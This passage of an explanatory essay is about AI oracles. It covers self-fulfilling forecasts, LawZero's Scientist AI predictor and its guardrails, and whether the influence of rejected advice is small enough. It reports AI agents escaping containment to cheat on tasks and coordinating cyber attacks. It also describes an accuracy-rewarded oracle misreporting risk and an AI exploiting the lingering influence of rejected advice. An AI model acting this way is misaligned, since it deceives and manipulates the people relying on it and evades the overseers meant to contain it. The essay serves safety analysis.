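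The bank is one of these cases. If customers fully believe the forecast, its expected squared error is:

expected squared error = 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p)

The oracle's expected error is highest at a forecast of 50%, the only forecast that would match the real chance of a run, and lowest at 0% and 100%. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would therefore do best, and equally well, by calling a run impossible or certain. The real chance would be 10% if it forecast 0% and 90% if it forecast 100%.

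| How the oracle chooses its forecast | Forecast if w = 1 | Chance of a run | Forecast if w = 0.15 | Chance of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score if nobody reads it (counterfactual oracle) | 10% | 18% | 10% | 11.2% |
| Best score if everyone reads it | 0% or 100% | 10% or 90% | 5% | 10.6% |
| Self-consistent | 50% | 50% | 11.4% | 11.4% |

When customers reject the oracle's forecast, how the oracle chose it hardly affects the chance of a bank run. The forecast can still be misleading, because an oracle whose answer everyone reads would score best by reporting about half the true risk.

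This example assumes that each increase in the forecast has the same effect, but real bank runs can have a tipping point. Suppose instead that customers withdraw their money once they think a run is more likely than not. The oracle forecasts a 90% chance of a run, and customers who reject the forecast still give it a weight of 0.15. Those who thought the chance was 10% now think it is 22%, so they leave their money in the bank. Those who thought it was 45% now think it is about 52%, so they withdraw. A forecast that everyone rejected could then still cause the run it predicted.

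When people's response to a forecast has a tipping point, a low forecast and a high one might each come true once published. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a purely predictive AI could in effect choose between such forecasts. Even an honest AI would then need some way to decide which forecast to give.

### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for an AI without goals comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Its planned system, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Fortune (2026) contrasts this approach with that of most leading AI companies, which are building agents.

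*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep a predictor from acquiring a motive. Its training data would distinguish "someone said X" from "X is true", so that it learned to explain what people write instead of imitating them. It would learn from a fixed set of data, and training would never reward it for what happened after people read its answers. Developers could add later events to the data for a future version, but only as ordinary observations.

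Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same training error, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies would have to misjudge 10,000 replies in the same direction to let the chatbot harm 100 users over 100 critical replies each. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all of them would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer that number only as an illustration, since real errors are not independent, and they have not shown that R is small for any specific threat.

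The theorem mainly addresses motive. For the effect on readers, the design has separate safeguards that treat publishing an answer as an action with consequences. The predictor estimates what will happen if the system releases a given answer, and the software around it looks for a self-consistent forecast, meaning an answer that will still be correct after release. If several answers qualify, the software chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none qualifies, it can choose the one that comes closest.

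For the bank whose customers fully believe the forecast, the software would therefore consider publishing a forecast of 50%. A guardrail then compares the predicted risk of harm if the system answers with the risk if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Here the risk of a run would rise from 10% to 50%, so the system would probably give no forecast. But silence could also affect the risk, because customers who learned that the system had refused to make a forecast about their bank might think a run was likely. Bengio and colleagues assume in their analysis that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and they say that cases where it carries its own risks need separate treatment.

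In principle, the same safeguards could take account of rejected advice. A good enough predictor would forecast that a doctor who rejects advice to give 80 millilitres of fluid will give 46, and the guardrail could treat that as a consequence of answering. But the predictor can only learn this from its data, and researchers have barely measured how long rejected advice influences people. The designers also have to specify which harms count, and they probably wouldn't include an extra 6 millilitres of fluid.

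Small effects could also add up over many answers. The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. Suppose it permits any answer that raises the log-odds by less than 0.1. One such answer could raise a 1% risk to about 1.1%. Fifty of them could raise it to about 60% if their effects accumulated fully. Bengio and colleagues recognise that their safety argument holds only if all the permitted answers together stay within an acceptable level of risk, and they say developers must check or assume this for each use. They leave the design of a running risk budget to future work.

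LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also acknowledges that its argument covers only the danger of the predictor developing hidden goals, not deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. A doctor drifting toward an honestly mistaken dose is closer to a one-off honest mistake than to anything the theorem rules out.

LawZero expects one important use of the predictor to be checking other AI systems' actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes installing a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and fixed rules then allow the patch, block it or send it to a person for approval. No reader can drift toward the predictor's estimate when software applies the rules, but a person who has to approve the patch may see the estimate and face the same difficulty as the doctor.

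### Whether the leftover influence is small enough

Supporters of oracles can reply that this effect is too small to undermine their case. In Dane County, a printed recommendation changed few bail decisions, even counting the advice the judge accepted. In the bank example, a weight of 0.15 raised the chance of a run by little more than one percentage point. This reply is strong when the adviser is about as capable as today's systems and its readers make separate decisions that they can revise. It is weaker when many people are near the same tipping point or can't reverse what they do.

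The experiments didn't test AI far more capable than any person, so applying their results to such AI relies on argument. Greater capability could increase the influence of rejected advice if the AI had a motive to do so and could predict which arguments would keep influencing people who rejected them. AI is already more persuasive than expert humans in conversations about politics, at least immediately afterwards. But simple anchoring takes no skill, so greater intelligence might add little to it. A more accurate AI would also pull people toward better answers more often. If people came to trust it on almost everything, they would rarely reject its advice, and the advice they accepted would be the more serious problem.

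The strongest reply is that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom compared oracles with AI that acts. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated to launch cyber attacks. An oracle that can only answer questions could do these things only through people. On a smaller scale, an automatic pump that followed the AI would have given the patient 80 millilitres an hour. The doctor rejected the advice and gave 46, which removed 85% of the AI's effect on the dose.

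That comparison supports the claim that oracles are safer than agents, but it doesn't show that an oracle's influence is reversible. A hospital deciding between an AI adviser and no AI at all would still have to count the other 15%. An agent's actions may also be easier to trace than an oracle's influence. A pump can record every dose it gives, but the doctor's chart doesn't show how much of her dose came from the AI.

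The advantage lasts only as long as the AI remains an adviser. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing a 2026 interview with Bengio, reports that the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI had been that "the world wants agents". Bengio now believes that developers can turn the same predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice, and think it may arrive too late to matter. If developers build such an agent, people will no longer decide on each of its actions, so what they do with its advice will matter less.

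Organisations can also restrict who reads an oracle's answers. The person who makes the final decision could judge the case without seeing the answers, as in the hybrid confirmation tree. Restricting access is easier for advice on a patient's dose than for a forecast about a bank, because the forecast could leak and influence people who never asked for it.

For some questions, a program can check an answer before anyone reads it. If an oracle writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a simple program can reject a faulty proof without a mathematician ever seeing it, and rejecting that proof doesn't change how the program checks the next one. But a doctor usually has to read a recommended dose to judge whether it is right for a particular patient.
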